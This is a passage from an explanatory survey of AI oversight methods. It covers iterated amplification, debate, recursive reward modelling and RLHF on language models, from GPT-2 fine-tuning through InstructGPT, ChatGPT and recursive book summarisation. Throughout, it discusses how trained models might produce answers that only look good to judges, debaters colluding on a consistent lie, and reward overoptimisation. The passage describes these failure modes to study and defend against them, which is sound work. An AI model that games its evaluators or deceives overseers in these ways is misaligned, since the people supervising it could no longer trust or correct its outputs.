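Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls to H, since modelling a person might require a high-quality language model. But they thought the saving would probably still be large, because splitting up a question is easier than answering it without help.

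### What the toy tasks leave out

Unlike a person, the program that stood in for H always split questions correctly and never got tired or misread a reply. When the replies contradicted one another, it could return a question mark instead of an answer. The paper states that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The results also don't show that a model could learn the untidy way a person would decompose them. OpenAI wrote that it planned to use an actual human later and that doing so would introduce complications.

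The tasks also had correct answers that a computer could find directly. This made X easier to grade, but amplification is meant for tasks where no such answers are available.

The researchers also simplified the choice of training questions. X can help with a subquestion only if it has practised questions of that kind. If the researchers had trained X only on thirteenth powers, it would never have learned sixth powers and could not have helped H. They chose the mix of questions so that every subquestion H might ask had a reasonable chance of coming up in training. That was easy for permutations. For the transit comparison, the developers would need to know in advance that H might ask about interest rates, borrowing and the reliability of ridership counts, or have a way to add such questions as H came up with them.

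### Expert iteration and the missing scoreboard

Amplification closely resembles *expert iteration*, a method used in game-playing programs. In expert iteration, a search or some other extra computation improves on a model's answers, the model trains on the improved answers, and the cycle repeats. An external measure, such as winning the game, defines success. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a line of stones.

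Their system has an "apprentice", a neural network that suggests a move immediately, and an "expert", a slower program that explores thousands of continuations before it chooses. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, and the expert searches for a good move in each. A new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices, and its suggestions then guide the expert's next searches towards promising moves.

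Search guided by an apprentice won 97 per cent of games against the same search without guidance. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search raised its win rate only to 56 per cent. Apprentices from late in training, which don't search at all, played better than experts from earlier in training. With the same number of search iterations as MoHex 1.0, the finished program won 75.3 per cent of its games against it. MoHex 1.0 is a version of the program that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. These results are good evidence that a model can keep learning from a stronger version of itself and that the gains build up.

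DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares the program with Christiano's proposal. One part of AlphaGo Zero predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and another predicts who will win. The program uses both to guide 1,600 steps of search, then trains the first part to predict the result of the search directly. The search corresponds to the amplification step, and the training corresponds to the distillation step. In Christiano's proposal, a method of coordinating many calls to the model replaces the search.

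Christiano and colleagues described their method as very similar to expert iteration, but said the key difference is that amplification has no external objective. The rules of Hex determine who has won, but no comparable rules determine which of two transit plans is better. The standard for a good answer is instead implicit in the subquestions H asks and in how H combines the replies. The method therefore needs a human. If there were an external measure of quality, a computer could search for the answer that scored best.

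The paper contrasts amplification with *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system watches what people do and infers what they want. For tasks beyond human ability, the system would need a model of how people's limitations affect their choices. Researchers could never confirm such a model, because they can't observe people's true preferences directly. Amplification avoids this problem by giving H more help, so there is no need to guess what H would want with it.

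Amplification's lack of an external objective is a disadvantage. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both sides play random moves, so AlphaGo Zero always gets some information from outside itself. Another participant there agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

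Training was stable, at least on the five toy tasks. X improved without a score and didn't settle into agreeing with its own mistakes. But it had more outside support than OpenAI's description of a method that "builds up a training signal from scratch" suggests. The lookups were always correct, and the rule for splitting up powers of a permutation is a mathematical identity. A correct program for H determines the right answer to every question, just as the rules of Hex determine the winner, although the answer may take much longer to work out. The experiments showed that X can learn those answers without anybody working them out in full. When H is a person, their way of splitting up questions also leads to some answer, but nothing guarantees that it is a good one.

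The success of game-playing programs is also weak evidence about safety. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observed that people often judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating alignment from capability. A program that plays better Go is also doing more of what its developers wanted, but an assistant that becomes better at planning may not be.

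### Copying the team or pleasing it

In the 2018 experiments, X learned to copy the team's answers, an approach called *imitative amplification*. Christiano and colleagues left another version, *approval-based amplification*, for later work. In this version, the team scores answers that X has written, and X trains to score well, much as in RLHF. One could take the 2017 system, replace the person comparing clips with a person who can consult several copies of the model, and leave the rest of the training method unchanged.

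The reported experiments had no reward model, although OpenAI's announcement mentioned a reward prediction system. The nearest equivalent in the paper is $H'$. Like the 2017 reward model, $H'$ is a learned substitute for a person whose time is limited, but it predicts H's next question or final answer, while the reward model predicts a person's judgment of the policy's behavior.

The choice between the two versions affects what X can learn and how it can go wrong. With approval, the team only has to recognise a good answer, so X could in principle find answers the team would never have thought of. Those could include answers that only look good to the team, the same problem the evaluators had with the robot hand. A council member who has several copies of the transit reviewer to check the ridership figures should be harder to fool than one reading alone, provided the copies report what they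 find.

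## How the oversight proposals of 2018–2020 differed

Two other proposals from 2018 also use AI systems to help a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving the judge assistants trained with RLHF on easier evaluation tasks. The debate paper was published five months before the amplification paper, but Irving and colleagues wrote that they had found debate while trying to better understand amplification.

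The schemes are easier to compare on a single task. Suppose a model, X, has to review a hundred-page report and say whether it makes a sound case for a new tunnel. The case is unsound because a forecast on page 61 counts everyone who changes trains as two passengers. The human judge, H, has an hour and doesn't know about the error.

Under plain RLHF, X writes several reviews and H compares them. If one review mentions the double counting, H can check page 61. If none does, H will pick the review that reads best, and X will learn to write more like it.

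Under imitative amplification, H writes the review with help from copies of X, and X learns to write what this team writes. Christiano and colleagues hoped that H could handle a hundred-page document by asking about smaller and smaller parts of it. The team will find the error if somebody thinks to ask whether the forecast counts anyone twice.

Under approval-based amplification, X writes the review, and the team of H and the copies scores it. X could then point out the double counting even if H would never have thought to ask about it, as long as the team can confirm the error.

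### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The debaters then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information as the winner, which makes the game zero-sum. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself as AlphaGo Zero did. After training, a user can ask the model for its opening answer and skip the debate.

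One debater, Alice, says that the report's case is sound. The other, Bob, says it isn't and shows H the table on page 61. Alice replies that a footnote corrects the figures, and Bob shows that the footnote covers only weekends. Alice has no further reply, and H can decide after reading a few lines of the report. This only works if the debaters can't fake the passages they show.

A full analysis of the report would follow every objection and reply, which is far too much for H to read. The debate follows a single path. Irving and colleagues argued that this path is evidence about the rest, because each debater chose the strongest argument available. They compared judging a debate to watching strong players finish a game of Go, where a novice who can't judge the opening move can still count the score at the end. Since debaters are expected to choose their strongest argument, one who abandons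 it for another concedes that it failed and should lose.

The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show where this holds.

They also used complexity theory to estimate how far a limited judge could get. Replace H with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If this algorithm has to answer questions by itself, it can solve the class of problems called P. If a model proposes an answer $x$ and H only checks it, the question becomes whether

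$$\exists x.\, H(q,x) = 1,$$

meaning that some $x$ exists which H accepts. This gives the class NP, and Irving and colleagues compared it to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model can find answers that H can only recognise. If an opponent can respond with any objection $y$, Alice needs an answer that survives all of them:

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\, H(q,x,y) = 1.$$

Each further turn of the debate adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

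A version of their example about counting prime numbers shows how so little checking can be enough. Suppose the report's forecast is the sum of 1,024 entries and Alice vouches for the total. She states a subtotal for each half, and H checks that the two add up to the total. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and Alice splits that half again. After ten rounds only one entry is left, and H checks it against the source. If Alice's total was wrong, at least one half must be wrong at every stage, so Bob can trace the error to a single entry. If everything she said was true, the last entry will match the source whichever halves Bob picks.

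This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues called it only an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later described games in which the debater with the correct answer has the advantage even with limited computing time.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) describes several ways the method could fail. Checking a forecast by repeatedly splitting the calculation in half fails if the forecast comes from a simulation with random events, because a dishonest debater could choose random numbers that each look plausible but together produce a very unlikely result. Debate also narrows a question to one line of evidence. That works if the evidence combines by addition, but the case against building a tunnel, for example, may rest on a dozen weak considerations. Training could also go in circles if both debaters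 become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a version that lies again.

Irving and colleagues admitted that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They thought that trying to fix this by rewarding both debaters when both seem honest would make matters worse, because the debaters could then cooperate on a consistent lie.

The only experiment in *AI safety via debate* (2018) used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw just a few pixels, which the debaters chose while arguing for different digits. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The debaters couldn't use misleading rhetoric, so the experiment doesn't test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in the kind of argument a person would have to judge. Experiments with language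 models came later, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues started from *reward modelling*, their term for RLHF. To extend it to outcomes the user can't evaluate, they proposed applying it repeatedly. The user first trains an agent $X_1$ with unaided feedback. At each later step $k$, the previous agent $X_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate what $X_k$ does.

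For the tunnel report, the developers might train one assistant to summarise chapters and another to check whether tables agree with each other. H can judge this work more easily than a review of the whole report. H then uses the assistants' findings to score X's reviews, and X trains on those scores. H will learn about page 61 if the table checker works correctly.

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to produce one score would take a lot of time. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. These jobs are all simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them.

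The assistants are therefore trained on tasks different from those of the agent they help to judge, and these tasks have to be narrower and easier. In the 2018 version of amplification, by contrast, the copies of X all answer questions, as X itself does. Leike and colleagues reduced this difference by allowing the assistants and the agent to share parameters or even be copies of one model.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) makes two assumptions: that the agent can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper notes that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. If X only says that the case for the tunnel is unsound, checking this takes H as much work as answering the question from scratch. Asking for an explanation solves the problem, since checking an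 explanation is usually easier than coming up with one. X should therefore write a review that explains its verdict.

H also has to divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks for double counting, X gains nothing by looking for it, and its reviews could catch less of it while their scores rise. Leike and colleagues suggested training one agent to propose how to divide up the evaluation and another to point out what the division omits.

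The proposal for recursive reward modeling left open whether errors would accumulate. For example, a table checker that misses one error in twenty might help train a reviewer that misses more, and that reviewer might then help judge something harder. If developers could keep these errors within bounds, an inductive argument similar to the one for amplification would apply.

### The schemes in one notation

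The schemes handle the tunnel report as follows:

| Scheme | Who answers subquestions | What H sees | What X trains on | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Nobody | The report and X's reviews | A reward fitted to H's judgements | H can recognise the better review unaided |
| Imitative amplification | Copies of X | The copies' answers and small parts of the report | The reviews that the team writes | H can split the question into parts that X can learn to answer |
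| Approval-based amplification | Copies of X | X's review, the copies' answers and small parts of the report | A reward fitted to the team's judgements | The team can recognise a good review, and X can't fool it |
| Debate | The debaters, each defending an answer | Two answers, a short exchange and quoted passages | Winning and losing | Lying is harder than refuting a lie |
| Recursive reward modelling | Assistants that learned easier evaluation tasks | X's review and the assistants' findings | A reward fitted to the judgements of H with assistants | Evaluating is easier than doing, and errors don't build up |

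Let $q$ be a question, $a$ an answer, and $r_J$ a reward model fitted to the judgements of some judge $J$. RLHF uses H as the judge and trains X to achieve

$$\max_X\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim X(q)}\big[\, r_H(q,a) \,\big],$$

which is the highest average reward over the answers X gives. Approval-based amplification replaces the judge with the team:

$$\max_X\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim X(q)}\big[\, r_{\text{Amplify}^H(X)}(q,a) \,\big].$$

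For recursive reward modelling, the agent in training is $X_k$ and the judge is $\text{Amplify}^H(X_{k-1})$. Imitative amplification has no reward model. The team writes the answer, and X learns to give that answer a high probability:

$$\max_X\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{Amplify}^H(X)(q)}\big[\, \log p_X(a \mid q) \,\big].$$

In both versions of amplification, the developers keep the team fixed while X adjusts to it, then build a new team from the improved X.

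Debate needs a reward that depends on the whole exchange, and one debater tries to raise that reward while the other tries to lower it. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, as in the 2017 work on human preferences, because people wouldn't have time to judge every debate.

If H never asks a subquestion, H doesn't use the copies of X, so $\text{Amplify}^H(X) = H$ and the formula for approval-based amplification becomes the formula for RLHF. Recursive reward modelling is also RLHF at its first step, and if two debaters state their answers and then stop, H compares two answers, as in RLHF. Imitative amplification without subquestions, however, trains X to predict H's own answers, which is ordinary supervised learning.

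The reduction proves that RLHF is a special case of approval-based amplification, but that doesn't make RLHF's success evidence for amplification, because the special case leaves out the subquestions, which are the part in doubt. Similarly, an image classifier that learns from human labels is a special case of imitative amplification, but its success isn't evidence that people can usefully split up hard questions. The reduction also doesn't cover the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, which was imitative.

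Approval-based amplification also matches the 2017 system less closely than it appears to from the formulas because, as people usually described it, it scores each answer by itself and doesn't add up reward over many steps. The two coincide when the whole task is to produce one answer, as in the tunnel review.

### How separate the proposals were

Leike and colleagues wrote that one can think of recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of supervised or imitation learning. The 2023 survey *AI Alignment* later described it similarly, as reward learning on an amplified version of the agent. A reader of these descriptions alone might conclude that DeepMind had built on Christiano's proposal.

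Leike gave a different account in an online discussion of his paper. He wrote that while his team was developing recursive reward modelling, they had understood amplification to be "quite different", taking it to mean what their paper calls imitating expert reasoning. In the paper's example, an expert estimates how many pineapples there are in Denmark by asking about the population, how many each Dane eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. A model learns to reproduce these steps, and further training improves the model. Recursive reward modelling doesn't require anyone to show their reasoning, because users only have to evaluate outcomes. Leike and colleagues expected imitating expert reasoning to produce agents that were easier to interpret and trust, but doubted it would be as economically competitive.

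Leike remarked that debate, recursive reward modelling and even AlphaGo all seemed to count as amplification, and that he found it unclear what didn't. Christiano replied that amplification was a very general framework with two parts. One part makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task among several calls to it, and the other uses the resulting expert to train an efficient agent. He wrote that recursive reward modelling fitted this framework but that, as he understood it, Leike's team had arrived at it mostly independently. He had meant the framework as a tool for analysis, not a claim to have had the idea first, and he expected people to develop training methods of this form even if they never read his work.

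By both men's accounts, the two proposals share a structure but arose mostly independently. Calling a later method "a form of amplification" in Christiano's broad sense therefore describes how the method works, without implying anything about where its developers got the idea.

Debate grew out of work on amplification, but Christiano said that on the face of it debate isn't an instance of amplification, because it doesn't have amplification's two parts. He and Irving still believed that the two methods were nearly equivalent, in that they would probably either both work or both fail.

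Irving and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why amplification and debate are closely related. The complexity class PSPACE can be defined by games of polynomial length between two opponents, which resemble debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, which resembles amplification. The methods also need similar components. Amplification needs one component to answer questions, another to ask subquestions and a third to combine the replies. The answerer corresponds to one debater, and the combiner corresponds to the judge. The questioner differs most from its counterpart, the other debater, because it learns from human examples while a debater learns by trying to beat an opponent. If developers trained the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answerer's replies, amplification would be much closer to debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also calls the two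 methods closely related.

In amplification, a separate copy of the model answers each subquestion and has no stake in the final verdict, whereas in debate the replies come from a debater who is defending an answer. Christiano and colleagues called this the largest conceptual difference between the methods. Debate has an advantage when nobody knows what to ask. If one of the 1,024 tables in a report is wrong, a debater can point to it. A person who searches by repeatedly dividing the tables in half needs ten levels of subquestions to reach it, and someone must still recognise the mistake at the last level. Amplification could gain the same advantage by training the questioner as an opponent.

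Two people who had worked on both ideas predicted the near-equivalence, and their prediction rested on an analogy with perfect players and perfect recursion. The methods would plausibly fail together on questions that people can't reduce to checkable pieces, but it is less clear that they would fail together for other reasons, such as unstable training.

### Reinforcement learning inside amplification

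The 2018 experiments used supervised learning, so it wasn't clear to outsiders what amplification with reinforcement learning would look like. William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the imitative and reinforcement learning versions correspond closely when computation is unlimited.

Let $S(a)$ be the score that the team gives answer $a$. In what Saunders called the imitation version, the software samples many possible answers, keeps the one with the highest score, and adjusts X to make that answer more likely. In the reinforcement learning version, X produces an answer $a$, and training adjusts X by

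$$S(a)\,\nabla \log p_X(a),$$

where $\nabla \log p_X(a)$ is the direction of adjustment that makes $a$ more likely. Answers with higher scores get a stronger push. With perfect training and unlimited computation, both versions end up giving the answer that maximises $S$.

Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, two other participants in the discussion, objected that the first procedure isn't imitation. Shah pointed out that if $S$ were any other reward, people would call the procedure reinforcement learning by random search. Imitating the team would mean asking it for its own answer many times and training X on those answers.

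The distinction affects what X learns. Suppose the team would score an accurate review of the tunnel report at 0.8, and a slick review with an error the team can't detect at 0.9. Reinforcement learning favours the slick review once X comes across it. Under imitation, X learns to write what the team would have written, which may well be the accurate review.

Saunders replied that he had in mind a human who may do anything, including asking the copies to search all possible answers for the one with the highest score. If H does that, the team itself will produce the slick review, and X will copy it. One could tell H to run only limited searches, but somebody would have to work out which searches are safe and whether the system would still be capable enough. The reply is good, but it changes the claim. It shows that imitation can be as risky as reinforcement learning if H searches without limit,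 so the safety of the imitative version depends on the instructions H follows.

Dai raised a related worry about long training. If some bad answers can exploit weaknesses in the team's judgement, X will eventually produce one, receive a high score and learn to give it more often. Saunders agreed and thought the problem affected both versions. He hoped the team could use more computation to check each new answer as the number of answers grew, but acknowledged nobody had yet worked this out.

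Shah also asked why amplification would need reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning is usually used to work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward, and here X gives one answer and gets one score. Christiano replied that X writes its answer one word at a time, so training still has to work back from the score to the words. He added that when he described amplification, he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step. This is stronger evidence of a link with RLHF than the 2018 experiments, because it means that he normally pictured the method as training on a reward from the team, and that the published version was a simplification. He also mentioned a variant in which H evaluates X's behaviour with the help of an interactive assistant. Shah asked whether that was recursive reward modelling.

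### Whether to copy the team or seek its approval

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, made the most detailed comparison of the period in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He judged each proposal by four criteria. *Outer alignment* is whether people would be happy with a model that really pursued the training objective. *Inner alignment* is whether training produces a model that pursues this objective rather than another. The other two criteria are whether developers could afford the training and whether the finished system could do the work that people want from advanced AI. Hubinger warned that he was analysing his own versions of the proposals, with added safeguards such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

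His analysis favours imitative amplification on outer alignment. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, X would become HCH, an imagined tree of humans who consult further humans. People can at least reason about this tree, because they know something about how humans behave and can choose the humans and their instructions.

Approval-based amplification leads to a different tree. The model at the top is trained to win the approval of a human who consults an earlier model. That earlier model was trained to win the approval of another human, who consulted a still earlier model, and so on. If people sometimes approve of convincing nonsense, a model at any level may have learned to produce it, and the humans above will rely on its advice. Hubinger found it hard to see how to guarantee that this tree was aligned. He had the same difficulty with recursive reward modelling, whose tree also mixes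 humans with models trained on learned rewards. For debate, one would have to know whether honesty is the winning strategy when both players are far better at arguing than the judge.

He noted that H could turn approval back into imitation by choosing an answer before seeing X's, then scoring X's answer by how close it is to H's own. In an earlier online post, he had doubted that this would work, because seeing X's answer could change how H thinks about the rating.

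The case for approval-based amplification is mostly about capability. Hubinger thought that models trained for approval might produce ideas that no human in HCH would have had. He thought imitative amplification would fail on any problems that need insights a tree of people can't reproduce. He also warned that an approval-based system will look better than it is if it takes a long time to find out that an idea is bad, as with a tunnel that takes ten years to build.

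Readers of Hubinger's earlier post challenged his confidence in HCH. One observed that human society is also a collection of humans, and it often does things no single intelligent person would choose to do. Another argued that anyone can make HCH safe by telling its members to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling HCH aligned means little unless one also says how capable it is. Hubinger accepted the point and restated his view that careful instructions were more likely to leave HCH too weak to compete than to leave it misaligned.

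Christiano had meanwhile moved towards the approval-based version, as had Ought, an organisation that studied how people divide up reasoning tasks. Their reasons are known mainly from a summary by someone who had discussed this by email with Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders. According to the summary, Christiano saw a serious problem with imitation once the team became too capable for X to copy. An answer close to the team's may be much worse. For example, a weak chess player who copies a grandmaster's sacrifice but can't find the follow-up will do worse than one who makes a safe move. With approval, the team can prefer the best answer X can give.

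The summary also reports that Saunders, and presumably Christiano, thought approval-based amplification could be outer aligned too, but that Saunders had not yet given a full argument for this. Saunders also saw a practical advantage in the approval-based version, since experiments with people were easier to run on it.

Saunders wrote that he would use imitation wherever people could solve a problem by splitting it up without searching for high-scoring answers, and fall back on approval only where necessary. He worried that many problems might need such a search, including the problem of finding better ways to split up questions than people already use.

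## Human feedback on language models, 2019–2022

While Christiano, Hubinger and others discussed how an overseer with AI assistants should train a model, OpenAI was applying RLHF to language models using raters who had no such assistants. Many of the same people worked on both. Christiano co-wrote four OpenAI papers on training language models from human feedback between 2019 and 2022. All four cite the 2018 paper on amplification, but only the one on summarising books combined the two methods.

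### Raters who liked copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent text. Raters read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the happiest or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 choices, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for descriptiveness. The 2017 system needed about as many comparisons to learn one Atari game. GPT-2 probably needed so few because it could already write cheerful sentences and only had to learn which ones people wanted.

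Training worked less well for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. After 60,000 human choices, the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98 per cent of the time for news and 71 per cent for Reddit, mostly skipping greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred the copied sentences to summaries written by people 84 per cent of the time for news and 96 per cent for Reddit. They liked the results even more when a rule copied the first three sentences of every article.

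The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and a rater in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. Copying also made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries themselves, they found 29 accurate, compared with 19 from a model that had imitated human-written summaries. Even so, Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had been measuring something other than the quality the researchers wanted. The same problem had occurred with the robot hand in 2017.

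### Three steps and a penalty

OpenAI later settled on a three-step procedure. Suppose a customer asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

1. A contractor writes a good story, and the model learns to imitate it along with thousands of other *demonstrations*.
2. The model writes several stories, and a contractor ranks them. Nine stories give 36 pairs. A reward model trains on these pairs with the same preference formula as in 2017, and learns to give the better story a higher number.
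3. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers.

Developers can then collect rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the second and third steps.

The reward in the third step includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ the probability that it would have given it at the start of reinforcement learning. Training maximises the average of

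$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

If the model is as likely to write this answer as it was at the start, the logarithm is zero, so there is no penalty. If the answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is about $2.3\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the answers the model now writes is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

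The constant $\beta$ sets how far the reward model can overrule the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues gave the policy that would maximise this reward exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two stories were equally likely at the start and the reward model scores one a point higher, the best policy produces that story 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$.

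The penalty keeps the model's answers varied and close to the kind of text that raters have already judged, where the reward model is most likely to be right. The 2017 system had relied on a steady supply of new comparisons to keep its reward model accurate. In the happiness task, raters judged only the mood, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent. Without it, the model produced strings of upbeat words that didn't form sentences.

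A coding mistake showed that the penalty guarantees little beyond fluent text. The mistake reversed the reward, so the model was trained to get low scores, but it also changed the penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

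RLHF also became more like approval-based amplification when it was applied to language models, because a language model writes one answer and gets one score, whereas the robots trained in 2017 collected reward over many steps.

### Better raters and their limits

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues again worked on summarizing Reddit posts, this time with larger models and while supervising the raters much more closely. They collected comparisons in large batches, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters came to agree with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

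The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. After training with human feedback, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit posters' own 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated the posters. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, it was about 65 per cent after a correction for the model's longer summaries. This model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had trained only on Reddit.

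Stiennon and colleagues then varied $\beta$ to see how far they could optimise against an earlier reward model. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but liked them less as optimisation increased, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people thought worse. Gao and colleagues later measured the same reversal using a model as the judge instead of people. A penalty can therefore delay overoptimisation, but the developer still has to choose its strength.

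Collecting the training data took thousands of hours of raters' time, even though a person can read a post and both summaries in a couple of minutes. The paper named tasks that people can't easily evaluate as a particular interest for future work, and cited amplification for the idea of training models to help with the evaluation.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the three steps to almost anything a customer might type. They started with GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet and would often answer a request with more requests of the same kind, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for some 33,000. Most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models. The team used another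 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning.

Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Some of that gap arose because GPT-3 was not set up to follow instructions. The figure fell to 71 per cent when the researchers added a few worked examples to its prompt. Training GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations closed more of the gap, and training it with the reward model then improved the answers further.

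On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but showed no improvement on tests of social bias. Training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original pre-training into the new training. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

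InstructGPT learned the behaviour its raters rewarded, some of it unintended. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. They also acknowledged that the model followed the preferences of a particular group of people. The contractors mostly lived in the United States or South-East Asia, agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone.

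The InstructGPT researchers generally told contractors to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge. This makes sense for collecting clean data, but it means the most successful test of RLHF largely avoided the tasks for which Christiano had proposed amplification. InstructGPT did learn to answer questions about code, although such questions made up a tiny part of its training data, so some of what it learned from easy questions carried over to others. The researchers gave examples of this but didn't measure how much carried over.

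"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) described RLHF as an "important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems", and cited the amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling papers.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to the announcement, the company trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. Contractors now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

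RLHF had barely changed by the time ChatGPT was released, but ChatGPT led far more people to use something built with it. Until then, RLHF had mostly interested machine learning researchers, and its developers at OpenAI had presented it as alignment research. Afterward, it became widely known as the step that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and other companies adopted versions of it. Many people who learned about RLHF this way had no reason to connect it with iterated amplification. RLHF's success also started an argument about whether alignment researchers had sped up commercial AI.

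ChatGPT's popularity is weaker evidence for RLHF than the InstructGPT experiments, in which Ouyang and colleagues compared models trained with human feedback to the same models without it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a newer model, a chat window and free access all at once, and the public had no version of the model without human feedback to compare it with.

### A tree of summaries

Six months before the InstructGPT paper, much of the same team published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in training a model to summarise whole novels. Such summaries take a long time to check. A contractor needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary. Plain RLHF would have required somebody to read the book before comparing any summaries.

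They divided the job into a tree of smaller tasks. A program first cuts the book into passages of a few hundred words, and the model summarises each one in a short paragraph. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these paragraphs, and the model summarises the result. Each of these new summaries covers roughly a chapter's worth of text, although the program's sections don't always match the real chapters. The program joins up to eight of them at a time for the model to summarise, and the process repeats until there is a single summary of the book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 chapter-sized sections, usually with two more levels above them.

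A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense by itself, so the model also receives as many summaries of the earlier text as will fit. For example, when it summarises pages 5 and 6, its input includes its summaries of pages 1 to 4.

Every task in the tree is much the same. The model takes a page or two of text, either from the novel or from its own earlier summaries, and writes a shorter version. One model could therefore do the tasks at every level.

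### Why the rater needn't read the book

For a passage, the rater reads the original text and compares two summaries of it. Reading took about two and a half minutes, and each comparison took another minute and a half. For a chapter, the rater reads the passage summaries that the model received and decides which of two chapter summaries covers them better. For the whole book, the rater reads only the last few summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time people spent on the roughly 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 books if contractors had had to read each one.

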